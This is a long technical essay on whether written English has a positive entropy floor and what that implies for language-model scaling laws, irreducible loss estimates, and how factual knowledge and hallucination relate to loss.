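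A code length is an upper bound only if the predictor was built without using the test text. Brown and colleagues point out that a model could give their test sample a probability of one, for a loss of zero, and that even limiting the alphabet to characters in the sample would have invalidated their bound. This is a serious worry for models trained on much of the public web. Scheibner and colleagues therefore included dated BBC articles in their tests, so that they could use news from after a model's training. Shlegeris and colleagues checked for memorisation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that it guessed 57.9% of tokens correctly in passages from its training set and 58.0% in held-out passages. That suggests memorisation makes little difference on average, although a model could still have memorised a few widely copied texts.

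These estimates also don't all come from the same kind of English. Shannon found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. In a 1998 experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, eight people guessed letters from four books, and their upper bounds at 32 characters ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits. A difference of a tenth of a bit between studies means little unless they used the same text.

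### An entropy rate from the structure of a text

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates an entropy rate from the way a text divides into parts. A language model splits a story into a few coherent chunks, then splits each chunk again, continuing down towards single tokens. This produces a tree with the whole story at the top and its words at the bottom.

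They then compared these trees with random ones. In a random tree, a chunk of n tokens splits into at most K parts, and every way of placing the K − 1 dividers is equally likely. If there are Z(n) ways, the first split of an n-token text has an entropy of log Z(n). Adding the expected entropy of the later splits gives the entropy of the whole tree. For long texts, this total grows in proportion to length, so the entropy per token depends only on K.

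On a random sample of 50 stories from Reddit, K = 4 best matched the real chunk sizes, and with that value the formula gives about 2.5 nats per token. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a loss of 2.56 on the full collection of 925 stories. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people and 6 for modern poetry. The calculated rates were close to the measured losses and rose in the same order.

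Zhong and colleagues chose K from the sizes of the chunks, without using the losses, so their method did not guarantee the agreement across four kinds of text. The agreement also suggests that poetry is harder to predict than a children's story because poetry branches more at every level.

But the calculation assumes that the variety of random trees matches the variety of real texts. A tree records only where the cuts fall, so two stories can have the same tree and share no vocabulary. The entropy of a text should be the entropy of its tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. If the tree accounted for 2.5 nats per token and the total were at most 2.56, only 0.06 nats per token would be left for the choice of words, which is hard to believe.

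More likely, real trees vary less than random ones with similar chunk sizes, and the close match is partly luck. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world, and that the rate can be sensitive to how the smallest chunks split. They present the tree as a major component of the entropy, not a full account of it. If a stronger model reached a loss clearly below 2.5 on unseen stories of the same kind, that would mean the random trees overstate the entropy of the real ones.

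## The case that there is no floor, or none in sight

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the results of Shannon's guessing game with logarithmic scales on both axes. Shannon had thought that uncertainty about the next letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. On Hilberg's plot, about a dozen points lay roughly on a straight line, as they would if the uncertainty were still falling as a power of the context length.

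### Hilberg's conjecture

Hilberg proposed that the total entropy of a passage grows as the square root of its length, so a passage four times as long contains only twice as much information. The uncertainty about each new letter is the amount it adds to this total, so it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. If it were 1 bit after 100 letters, it would be 0.1 bits after 10,000 and 0.01 bits after a million. The entropy per letter would tend to zero, and a predictor with unlimited context would have no positive floor.

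A limit of zero would mean that an unlimited stretch of earlier text completely determines the next letter. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, thought this unrealistic, though he added, "But we may be wrong." He preferred a weaker version of the conjecture, which leaves room for a floor. In its usual form,

entropy of n letters = h × n + c × n^β

where β is between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the next letter is then about h + cβ/n^(1−β). The second part shrinks to nothing as the context grows, and h, the entropy rate, remains. Hilberg's original conjecture is the special case in which h is zero and β is one half.

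Most researchers assume that h is positive, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes Hilberg's original conjecture as "now considered too strong". The evidence for the conjecture was thin. In *Multiperiodic Processes*, Dębowski (2023) points out that Hilberg had only estimates from human guesses with at most 100 letters of context, and that fits of a power law plus a constant can be numerically unstable.

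But nobody has shown that h is positive either. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) calls the question open. Tanaka-Ishii used repeated passages in novels to estimate how entropy grows with passage length. She left the h × n term out of her formulas because she could not reliably separate it from the slower-growing part over the lengths she could measure.

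### From word frequencies to scaling laws

The weaker form of Hilberg's conjecture leads to a scaling law for language models. Dębowski (2025) proves this under stated assumptions in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starting from how often people use each word.

By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, with α slightly above 1. After t words of text, a reader has probably met most of the words whose frequency is above 1/t, and there are about t^(1/α) of them. The number of different words in a text therefore grows as t^β, where β = 1/α. This is Heaps' law, and it means that new words keep appearing, but less and less often.

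To get from vocabulary to entropy, Dębowski uses a toy language called the Santa Fe process. Every statement in it names a topic and gives a yes-or-no answer about it. Topic frequencies follow Zipf's law. Coin tosses settle all the answers before the text begins, and the answers never change. A topic's answer therefore gives the reader one bit of new information the first time the topic comes up and none after that. The total entropy of t statements follows Hilberg's law, because it is the sum of the entropy of the topic choices, which grows in proportion to t, and one bit for each different topic so far, which grows as t^β.

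The last step replaces the reader with a trained model. A model trained on t statements can learn only the answers they contain. The chance that the next statement is about a new topic falls as 1/t^(1−β), so the model's reducible loss can't fall faster than that. If n parameters can hold about n answers, the reducible loss also can't fall faster than 1/n^(1/β−1), however much data there is.

In compression experiments on several languages, β is about 0.8, which would make the exponents at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size. Hoffmann's fitted exponents are higher, at 0.28 for data and 0.34 for size, so the theory and the fits agree only roughly.

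The derivation works whether or not h is zero, so a power law in the loss is not evidence against a floor. In the toy language h is positive, because reading more text does not reveal which topic will come up next. A model could learn every answer and still have a positive loss. Dębowski also constructed a sequence of numbers that obeys Hilberg's law with h equal to zero. Each number recurs on its own fixed schedule, and only the starting points are random, so new information comes only from numbers that have not appeared before. He doubts that such a rigid sequence is a useful model of language, but it shows that Hilberg's original conjecture is mathematically possible.

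### Measurements at longer contexts

Language models let researchers test the conjecture on contexts a hundred times longer than Shannon's. Scheibner and colleagues used three public models (OLMo 2 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B) and trained a fourth, with 1.7 billion parameters, on at least a hundred times less data. They ran all four on nine collections of English text, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, narratives and poetry.

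The slow decline on web pages appeared with all four models. Three had almost identical code lengths beyond 1,000 characters of context. The fourth, the researchers' own, was somewhat worse and could take only 2,048 tokens of context, but its curve had a similar shape. Code lengths on Wikipedia also kept falling well beyond 1,000 characters, unlike those on poetry.

As the context grew, the models could predict a larger share of tokens almost with certainty, meaning that the models' own probabilities had an entropy close to zero. This accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy, and the other half came from a gradual fall across the remaining tokens. Short contexts produced no such group of near-certain tokens, so the rules of spelling and grammar don't seem to explain these tokens.

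Scheibner and colleagues also checked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred a given distance apart, and found a weak statistical dependence even between characters thousands of positions apart. On web pages the dependence fell very slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.12. On Wikipedia it seemed to drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

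These results are consistent with an entropy that vanishes at unlimited context, as Scheibner and colleagues note, but the decline is much slower than Hilberg's square-root law predicts. The measured decline may also exaggerate the fall in entropy. The tokens with the most context were also the furthest into the page, and the end of a long web page may simply be more predictable than the beginning. A model may also use the first few thousand characters to adjust to an unfamiliar kind of text, which would lower its code length even if the entropy stayed the same.

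During training, their own model soon got close to its final performance at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones. This suggests that additional data helps mainly by teaching models to use more distant text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, uses that idea to predict the scaling exponent.

To learn that tokens n places apart are related, a model has to distinguish a real correlation from chance. In a training set of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. Real correlations weaken with distance, as 1/n^δ, and fall to that level at P^(1/(2δ)) tokens, which is therefore the longest context the model can learn to use. If the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as 1/n^γ when the context length n grows, then the loss approaches its limit as 1/P^(γ/(2δ)) when the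 training set grows.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on two collections and then trained small transformers from scratch to test the prediction:

| Text | γ (uncertainty) | δ (correlation) | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The losses fell at about the predicted rates, with no constants adjusted to improve the fit. For TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss by 35%.

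The theory allows the loss to have a positive limit, but the predictions matched the measured losses without subtracting such a limit, which gives some support to the view that no floor is in sight. However, even the largest training sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. At that range the loss is still so far above any plausible floor that a floor would be hard to detect.

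### Formulas without a fixed constant

The first widely used scaling law for language had no floor. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws, in which every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 11%. They saw no deviation from a straight line on a log-log plot but did not believe the line could continue forever, "since natural language has non-zero entropy".

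"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimates where its power laws would break down. Under its fits, the most efficient way to use more compute is to make models much larger while increasing the data only slowly, so eventually there would be too little data to reach the loss that the compute law predicts. The contradiction appears at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token, though the paper warns that these values are highly uncertain. It conjectures that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the entropy per token. That is close to Hoffmann's original 1.69, but probably by luck, because the text and tokenizers were different and the corrected value is 1.82.

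Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas predict nearly the same losses over the range where both teams trained most of their models. The table shows each formula's predicted loss, in nats per token, when developers divide compute between model size and data as that formula recommends. The Hoffmann predictions use the original constants.

| Training compute (operations) | Kaplan's power law | Hoffmann's formula |
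|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.74 |

The curves diverge after about 10^22 operations. By 10^24, slightly more than Chinchilla's training compute, the loss predicted by the power law is already below Hoffmann's floor. Two formulas can therefore agree to within a few hundredths of a nat across a hundredfold range of compute and still have very different limits.

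A more recent formula, Farseer, brings back the possibility of a limit near zero. *Predictable Scale* (2025) gives it in the form

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

U(N), the loss that a model with N parameters would reach with unlimited data, replaces Hoffmann's constant E and size term. B and A also depend on N, so models of different sizes can learn from data at different rates. For natural language, the fitted U(N) is exp(−0.021 × N^0.169 − 0.091) bits per character. This gives 0.45 for a billion parameters, 0.33 for 10 billion and 0.10 for a trillion, and it approaches zero as N grows.

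The best comparison of the two kinds of formula comes from models trained on computer code. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 billion to 3.8 billion parameters and fitted both formulas to the same losses. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while Farseer's limit was 0.0000008. Farseer's average error was slightly smaller, at 0.82% compared with 1.03% for Hoffmann's.

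Farseer also predicted the loss better than Hoffmann's formula on three larger training runs that Luo and colleagues had kept out of the fit. The lowest measured loss among them was 0.2538, where Farseer predicted 0.2535 and Hoffmann's formula predicted 0.2623. Hoffmann's formula overestimated the loss in all three runs, as it would if its floor were too high.

This is decent evidence that 0.2193 is not the entropy of code, but much weaker evidence that the entropy is zero. The largest fitted model was only 19 times the size of the smallest, and estimating the limit at infinite size means extrapolating far beyond that range. A more practical test would be to keep training a 3.8-billion-parameter model on new code. With unlimited data, Farseer's formula implies a loss of about 0.18 for that model, and Hoffmann's implies about 0.23.

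Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit near zero. There are so many possible sequences of 4,095 tokens that a given one will almost never occur twice, even in a collection of trillions of tokens. A sequence that occurs only once has only one continuation in the collection, so the entropy of the next token, calculated from the collection's own frequencies, is zero.

But this argument would apply equally well to random noise. In a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no run of 50 tosses occurs twice, so every run of 50 "determines" the next toss in the record. Someone who memorised the whole record would still guess only about half of new tosses correctly. The argument shows that a large enough model could reach zero loss on text it has memorised. It has no bearing on the entropy of new text, which a floor on test loss is supposed to measure. Luo and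 colleagues measured loss on a private codebase that they had checked for overlap with the training data, so memorisation doesn't explain Farseer's better predictions.

### Why a slow decline does not settle the limit

A curve can fall across the whole measured range and still level off above zero. For example, the entropy per character after N characters of context might be 2/N^0.15, which tends to zero, or 0.2 + 2.13/N^0.212, which never goes below 0.2. Both formulas give 1.00 bits at 100 characters and 0.50 at 10,000, and in between they differ by less than 0.02 bits. At 100 million characters they give 0.13 and 0.24, but few continuous texts are anywhere near that long. Since nobody knows the correct formula in advance, a difference of 0.02 bits in the middle of the range would not show whether the entropy has a floor.

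The limit may not even be well defined. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and Dębowski doubts that anyone could identify the correct distribution for all the texts people might write.

Even if the entropy rate were exactly zero, it would apply only to a reader with unlimited earlier text, and a one-line question gives a model perhaps 100 characters. Whether the model can answer depends much more on what it learned in training. In Dębowski's toy language, a model that has seen the topic before can give the right answer after a single line, but one that hasn't has only a 50% chance of being right, however much text it gets about other topics.

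## How much of today's loss could still be removed

Better models could remove between 3% and 8% of a leading model's loss if the central estimates of irreducible loss are right. Lower estimates fit the evidence nearly as well and would leave more than 20% to remove. The share is hard to estimate precisely because it depends on the small difference between the measured loss and the irreducible loss.

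### The estimates on one scale

The table gives each estimate in bits per character, which for English is nearly the same as bits per byte. The conversions assume four characters per token for the Chinchilla runs, as Bryant and Liu do, and 4.03 for the Reddit stories, the average that Scheibner and colleagues found for narratives. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are Chinese models with public weights.

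| Estimate | Text | Context | Bits per character | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | biography | 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 | lower and upper bounds |
| Ren and colleagues' guessing game | newspaper | 70 characters | 1.41 | upper bound |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's neural network | news | unlimited | 1.12 | extrapolation |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Zhong and colleagues) | Reddit stories | story so far | 0.92 | upper bound |
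| Hoffmann and colleagues' floor | web, books, news, code | models' maximum | 0.61 | extrapolation |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' floor, same runs | same | same | 0.66 | extrapolation |
| Bryant and Liu's floor, same runs | same | same | 0.53 (0.15 to 0.68) | extrapolation |
| Kimi K2 | educational web pages | up to 512 bytes | 0.638 | upper bound |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' floor | same | same | 0.593 | extrapolation |
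| GLM-4.5 | web pages, 2019 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.602 | upper bound |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' floor | same | same | 0.556 (0.461 to 0.602) | extrapolation |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | web pages, August 2026 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.481 | upper bound |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' floor | same | same | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) | extrapolation |

Much of the spread in this table is unrelated to how far models can improve, and some of it comes from converting tokens to characters. The re-estimated Chinchilla floor of 1.82 nats per token is 0.66 bits per character if a token averages four characters, but 0.55 if it averages 4.79, as OLMo's tokens do on web pages.

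The choice of text matters even more. With the same limit on context, GLM-4.5 has a loss of 0.602 bits per byte on the web pages from 2019 and 0.509 on those from August 2026. That difference is about four times the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss and its estimated floor. The ranking of models also depends on the test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a lower loss than Kimi K2 on the August pages but a higher one, 0.682 compared with 0.638, on the educational pages with short contexts.

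Researchers disagree about which kinds of text are easier to predict. Shannon found scientific writing harder to guess than literary prose, while *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes academic and technical writing as usually having much lower entropy than general English. It cites an upper bound of 0.99 bits per character for Wikipedia.

Older estimates also differ because the methods had too little text to learn from, which makes some methods estimate too high and others too low. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists figures from 1.25 to 1.77 bits per character, and the highest came from matching repeated strings in a million characters by one author. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) counted word sequences to estimate the entropy of a word given the previous three. It estimated 3.46 bits per word for a billion-word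 collection, where the best models of the time had a loss of 4.55, but only 1.50 for a much smaller collection. The smaller figure is probably far too low, because when a sequence of three words occurs only once, the next word seems fully predictable.

A longer context lowers the floor itself. Scheibner and colleagues infer that if distant text helps only by revealing what kind of document one is reading, the entropy of web text would be less than half a bit per character once the kind of document was known. Neither more context nor scaling can remove the uncertainty that Majumdar traces to taste. If a task needs a loss below that part of the floor, Majumdar recommends redefining the task.

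Unlike the other rows, the three Chinchilla rows share the same training runs, text and context, so their floors differ only because researchers fitted and extended the curve differently.

### A trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens

The two published fits of Hoffmann's formula give a rough estimate of how much reducible loss would remain after a very large training run. For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, the original constants as printed give a loss of 1.79 nats per token. The reducible part is the sum of the size term, 0.034, and the data term, 0.069, which is 5.7% of the loss, or 5.3% with the unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a loss of 1.87, with a size term of 0.032 and a data term of 0.025, so 3.0% is reducible.

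Further scaling would then bring small gains. Making both the model and the data ten times larger would take about a hundred times the compute and lower the loss by 2.9% with the printed constants, or 1.7% with the re-estimated ones.

These numbers are only indicative, because the run is about 60 times larger, in both parameters and tokens, than any run used in the fits. The re-estimated floor also has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about half of the 0.057 nats that is reducible according to the formula.

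Since 2022, developers have also changed their mixtures of text and improved their training methods, so all the constants may be different now. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious whether the formula should count all the parameters or only those used for each token.

### A floor for new web text

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss with recent models and recent text. They took passages from 96 web pages collected in August 2026, so that the models were less likely to have trained on them. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, and the first 64 served only as context.

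Like Kim and colleagues, they used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Copies of a model trained from different random starting points disagree about some tokens, and averaging the logarithms of their probabilities gives a prediction with a lower loss than the copies have on average. This drop depends only on how much the copies disagree.

Combining the predictions of several copies of a model can show that some loss is reducible without an estimate of the irreducible loss. For three copies of a 9.7-billion-parameter model from Delphi, an open model family, this lowered the loss from 0.644 to 0.628 bits per byte, so at least 2.4% of the average copy's loss was reducible. The true share is probably much higher, because combining predictions doesn't remove errors that all the copies make. If the irreducible loss were 0.458 bits per byte, the share would be 29%.

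To estimate the floor, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a formula to 28 groups of models from five families. The formula is the sum of a floor common to all the families, a power law for the disagreement within each group, and another power law for the errors that the group's models share. They measured the disagreement directly and fitted the rest. The best fit had a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits.

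They then fixed the floor at each of a series of values, refitted the power laws for shared errors, and kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26% of the minimum. This gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. They lowered the top of the range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already reached that loss on the same text, and the floor can't be higher than a loss a model has reached.

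The reducible share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss is 4.9% with the working floor and 22% with the lowest floor. The highest floor is set at the model's own loss, so the share there is zero by definition. On the 2019 web pages, the same method gives 7.8% for GLM-4.5, with a range of 0 to 23%. For Kimi K2 on the educational pages, the share is 6.9%, but no floor below the working value was considered.

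The working floor may be too high. The five families trained on different text, so part of their loss may come from a mismatch with the test pages that scaling does not remove. The Pythia models also all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so making them larger could never remove the loss due to limited data. The fit has no separate term for either effect, so it may have counted some of this loss as part of the floor.

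DeepSeek's progress raises a similar doubt. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.527 bits per byte, and V4-Pro had 0.481. If the floor is 0.458, V4-Pro removed two-thirds of V3's reducible loss. At the rates fitted to the other families, a reduction that large from size alone would require a model 30 to 280 times larger than V3. If the floor is 0.375, V4-Pro removed only 30% of the reducible loss, which is much less surprising. Better data and training could also explain the improvement, so this evidence is only suggestive.

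Uncertainty about the floor also affects the choice between combining models and training a larger one. As models grow, disagreement between copies shrinks more slowly than their shared errors do, so combining models should eventually work better. For the Pythia family, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated the size at which two combined models would do better than a single model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same data. Their estimates ranged from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model, depending on the floor they assumed.

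### Why different floors fit the same data

Changes to one constant in a scaling curve can offset changes to another. Suppose one training run has a loss of 2.1 and another with ten times the compute has a loss of 2.0. If the floor is 1.8, the reducible loss fell by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. If the floor is 1.7, it fell by only a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3. A higher floor therefore requires a steeper power law, and the coefficient A changes to keep the curve close to the data.

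Smaller runs would barely help to tell these two curves apart. At a tenth of the smaller run's compute, the curves predict losses of 2.250 and 2.233, a difference not much larger than the error in the recovered Chinchilla losses. The curves differ much more above the larger run's compute. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 2,600 times that compute if the curve with the higher floor is right, and about 260 times if the one with the lower floor is.

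*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examines this problem using near-optimal sets, which contain every combination of constants whose error on the data is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible error. In an artificial example, the set was a long, curved region in which E, A and the exponent varied together. A standard fitting program returns only one point from such a region, and which point it returns can depend on its starting values.

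They fitted Hoffmann's formula, in roughly the standard way, to each of four real collections of 81 to 149 training runs, from Chinchilla, Llama 3, Delphi and a group at Apple. They then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well but gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute. The extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same target loss.

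These factors could be too small, because the search may have missed more extreme curves. They could also shrink with better fitting. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, so some of the alternatives only matched a mediocre fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei give ranges for the predicted losses, not for E itself, so their results don't directly give a range for the floor.

The range of predictions from near-best fits could be proved for a simpler formula, a single power law plus a constant floor, because it has only three constants. This formula was fitted to ten noisy data points generated from a curve with no floor, a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. Every fit within 1% of the best predicted a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The true curve gives about 0.045 there.

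Even the full range of near-optimal fits missed the true value, because all of them had the wrong shape. A change of slope had distorted the fitted constant. The same could happen with real models if their improvement slows at some scale without approaching a floor. The ranges that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give for the floor also assume that their power laws continue to hold.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

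A common test could remove most of the disagreement due to units, text and context. Researchers would score the strongest models, and a series of smaller ones built to the same recipe, on one collection of text written after all of them were trained. They would report bits per byte at several fixed context lengths.

Settling the disagreement over extrapolation would take larger runs held out of the fit, as in the Delphi project. The two sets of Chinchilla constants predict losses for the trillion-parameter run that differ by 0.08 nats per token, several times the error in the recovered Chinchilla losses. One such run, with the original text mixture and kind of model, could therefore show which prediction was closer.

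A stronger model can also directly rule out an estimated floor by achieving a loss below it. If the next model improved on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by slightly more than half as much as V4-Pro improved on V3, its loss on the August pages would fall below the working floor of 0.458, showing that the estimate is too high. Measured losses can't show that an estimate is too low, because a better model might still reduce the remaining loss.

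## How much of the loss is about facts, and whether entropy limits truthfulness

Even if we knew the floor exactly, we would not know how often a model must state falsehoods. A perfect predictor would still be unsure of the next token and would sometimes write a different one from the author's, but the result would usually be a different true sentence.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Vänern is". The next word could be "a", "the", "located" or "Sweden's", depending on what the writer wants to say about the lake and how. If eight continuations were equally likely and all led to true sentences, a perfect predictor would have a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, at this point and would never write a falsehood. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that splits its probability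 evenly between Sweden and Norway has a loss of only 0.69 nats, but it is wrong half the time.

Arora and Goyal prove that where a model's loss exceeds the entropy by ε nats, there is a two-way question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). An excess of 0.005 nats limits this probability to 10%, whether the entropy at that point is zero or several nats.

### Uncertainty over meanings

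Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the entropy of the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other.

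Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. The entropy of the wordings is 1.09 nats, but all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is zero. If the model had answered "Paris" five times and "Lyon" five times, both entropies would be 0.69 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for the ordinary entropy of the token sequences, and guessing would give 50%.

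Longer texts add uncertainty about what to mention next. When researchers had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence in a biography it had written, one version might describe the person's family and another their profession. Such differences reflect uncertainty about the order of the facts, but not necessarily about the facts themselves. The researchers therefore split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of GPT-4's answers.

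Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently, such as a common misconception in its training data. It can also group answers incorrectly, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service started.

A model's probabilities over meanings can be accurate even though training rewards it only for predicting tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For models with only pretraining, when about 70% of the sampled answers to a question agreed in meaning, that shared answer was right about 70% of the time. They suggest this is because miscalibration leaves an easy way to lower the loss. If such answers were right only 60% of the time, training could reduce the loss by lowering the probability of every wording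 of them. Reinforcement learning after pretraining and step-by-step reasoning before answering each broke this calibration.

### What ten unknown dates cost

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.9 nats per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, or 1,900 nats in total. The text gives the day and month of ten events, and the model has learned none of these dates. If it assigns equal probability to each day of the year, each date adds ln 365 ≈ 5.9 nats to the loss, so the ten dates account for 59 of the 1,900 nats.

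Learning all ten dates would lower the loss by 3.1%, to 1.84 nats per token. If the model already knew every other fact in the text, this small improvement would remove every factual error it could make when writing about these events.

That 3% is about as large as the entire reducible share in some estimates for a large run. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, the re-estimated Chinchilla constants leave 57 nats reducible per 1,000 tokens, slightly less than the loss from the ten unknown dates. The original constants leave 103 nats, enough for about 17 dates. With the lowest floor estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 22% of the loss is reducible, which at 1.9 nats per token would be 418 nats per 1,000 tokens, or about 71 dates. These counts are upper limits, because some of the reducible loss comes from style, grammar and reasoning. Even so, a model within a few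 percent of the floor can still lack many facts, and learning them all would not lower the floor.

Ten unknown dates per 1,000 tokens is probably too many for a strong model. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or roughly 18 per 1,000 tokens. A model missing ten of those 18 would not know more than half the facts in an encyclopedia. Many facts, such as a person's nationality, are also much easier to guess than a date.

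Zhao and colleagues then trained small models to look these facts up in a database, without rewarding them for memorising the answers. This lowered perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text by about 2 points on average. They also measured FActScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. The training raised this score from 14.0 to 31.9 for a model with 382 million parameters, but it fell to 12.8 when the researchers disconnected the database. Most claims were unsupported even with the database, which contained errors and sometimes returned the wrong entry.

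Because facts account for so little of the loss, average loss is a poor guide to what a model knows. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared small models after compression to fewer bits per parameter and found that models with the same change in perplexity differed twelvefold in how many definitions of rare words they had lost. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studied a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Models trained this way often wrote text with lower perplexity than ordinary models, but scored lower on factual accuracy (FActScore). This result is weaker evidence about loss, because a model can get low perplexity on its own writing just by writing predictable prose.

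Loss is more informative when researchers measure it only on the answer tokens. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-27B on questions about obscure facts, and the model failed more often when the correct answer had higher perplexity.

### Rare knowledge comes last

Pan, Wang and Li (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, propose a theory of which facts a model learns first. In their syntax-knowledge model, an imaginary writer produces each sentence by choosing a piece of knowledge and then a way to express it. The rules of expression are fixed, but the stock of knowledge keeps growing. As in Dębowski's toy language, a few facts come up constantly and most rarely.

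Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible learner's reducible loss per sentence is at most about

K/N^(1−α) + S/N

N is the number of training sentences, K and S are constants for knowledge and syntax, and α is between 0 and 1. A larger α means that rare facts make up more of the text. If α is one half, training on 100 times as much data divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 10. Late in training, nearly all of the reducible loss would therefore come from missing knowledge.

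A second result is that a model with limited capacity uses it best by learning the most common facts and ignoring those below some frequency, even if they appear many times in the training text. Pan and colleagues tested this on artificial biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others, and split the facts into four groups by frequency. As models grew, the loss fell first on the most common group, and the rarest group improved only in the largest models. Small models gave wrong answers about facts below a threshold frequency, which depended on the model's size.

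The artificial data makes this pattern cleaner than it would be in real text, where a model can often infer a rare fact from related ones. When every person appeared equally often, the loss instead barely changed until models reached a critical size, and then it dropped sharply.

If the theory is right, average loss gives very little weight to the facts a model learns last. A date that comes up once in a billion tokens adds only 5.9 billionths of a nat per token to the loss, even if the model hasn't learned it at all. But if a user asks for that date and the model guesses, the answer will almost always be wrong. Hallucination rates therefore depend heavily on how often people ask about obscure things, which the loss doesn't measure because it weights facts by how often people write about them.

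In the syntax-knowledge model, the floor contains only the writer's choice of what to mention and how to express it. False statements in real text add to the floor. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) derives the loss for a model that has memorised every fact and can identify which statements are true. If a share ρ of statements are true and the rest give a random answer, the loss is (1 − ρ) times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. If 1% of dates in the text were random, the loss would be 0.059 nats per date, even though the model has memorised all the dates. Such a model could be trained further to give the true dates instead of repeating the writers' errors.

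### Separating missing knowledge from open choices

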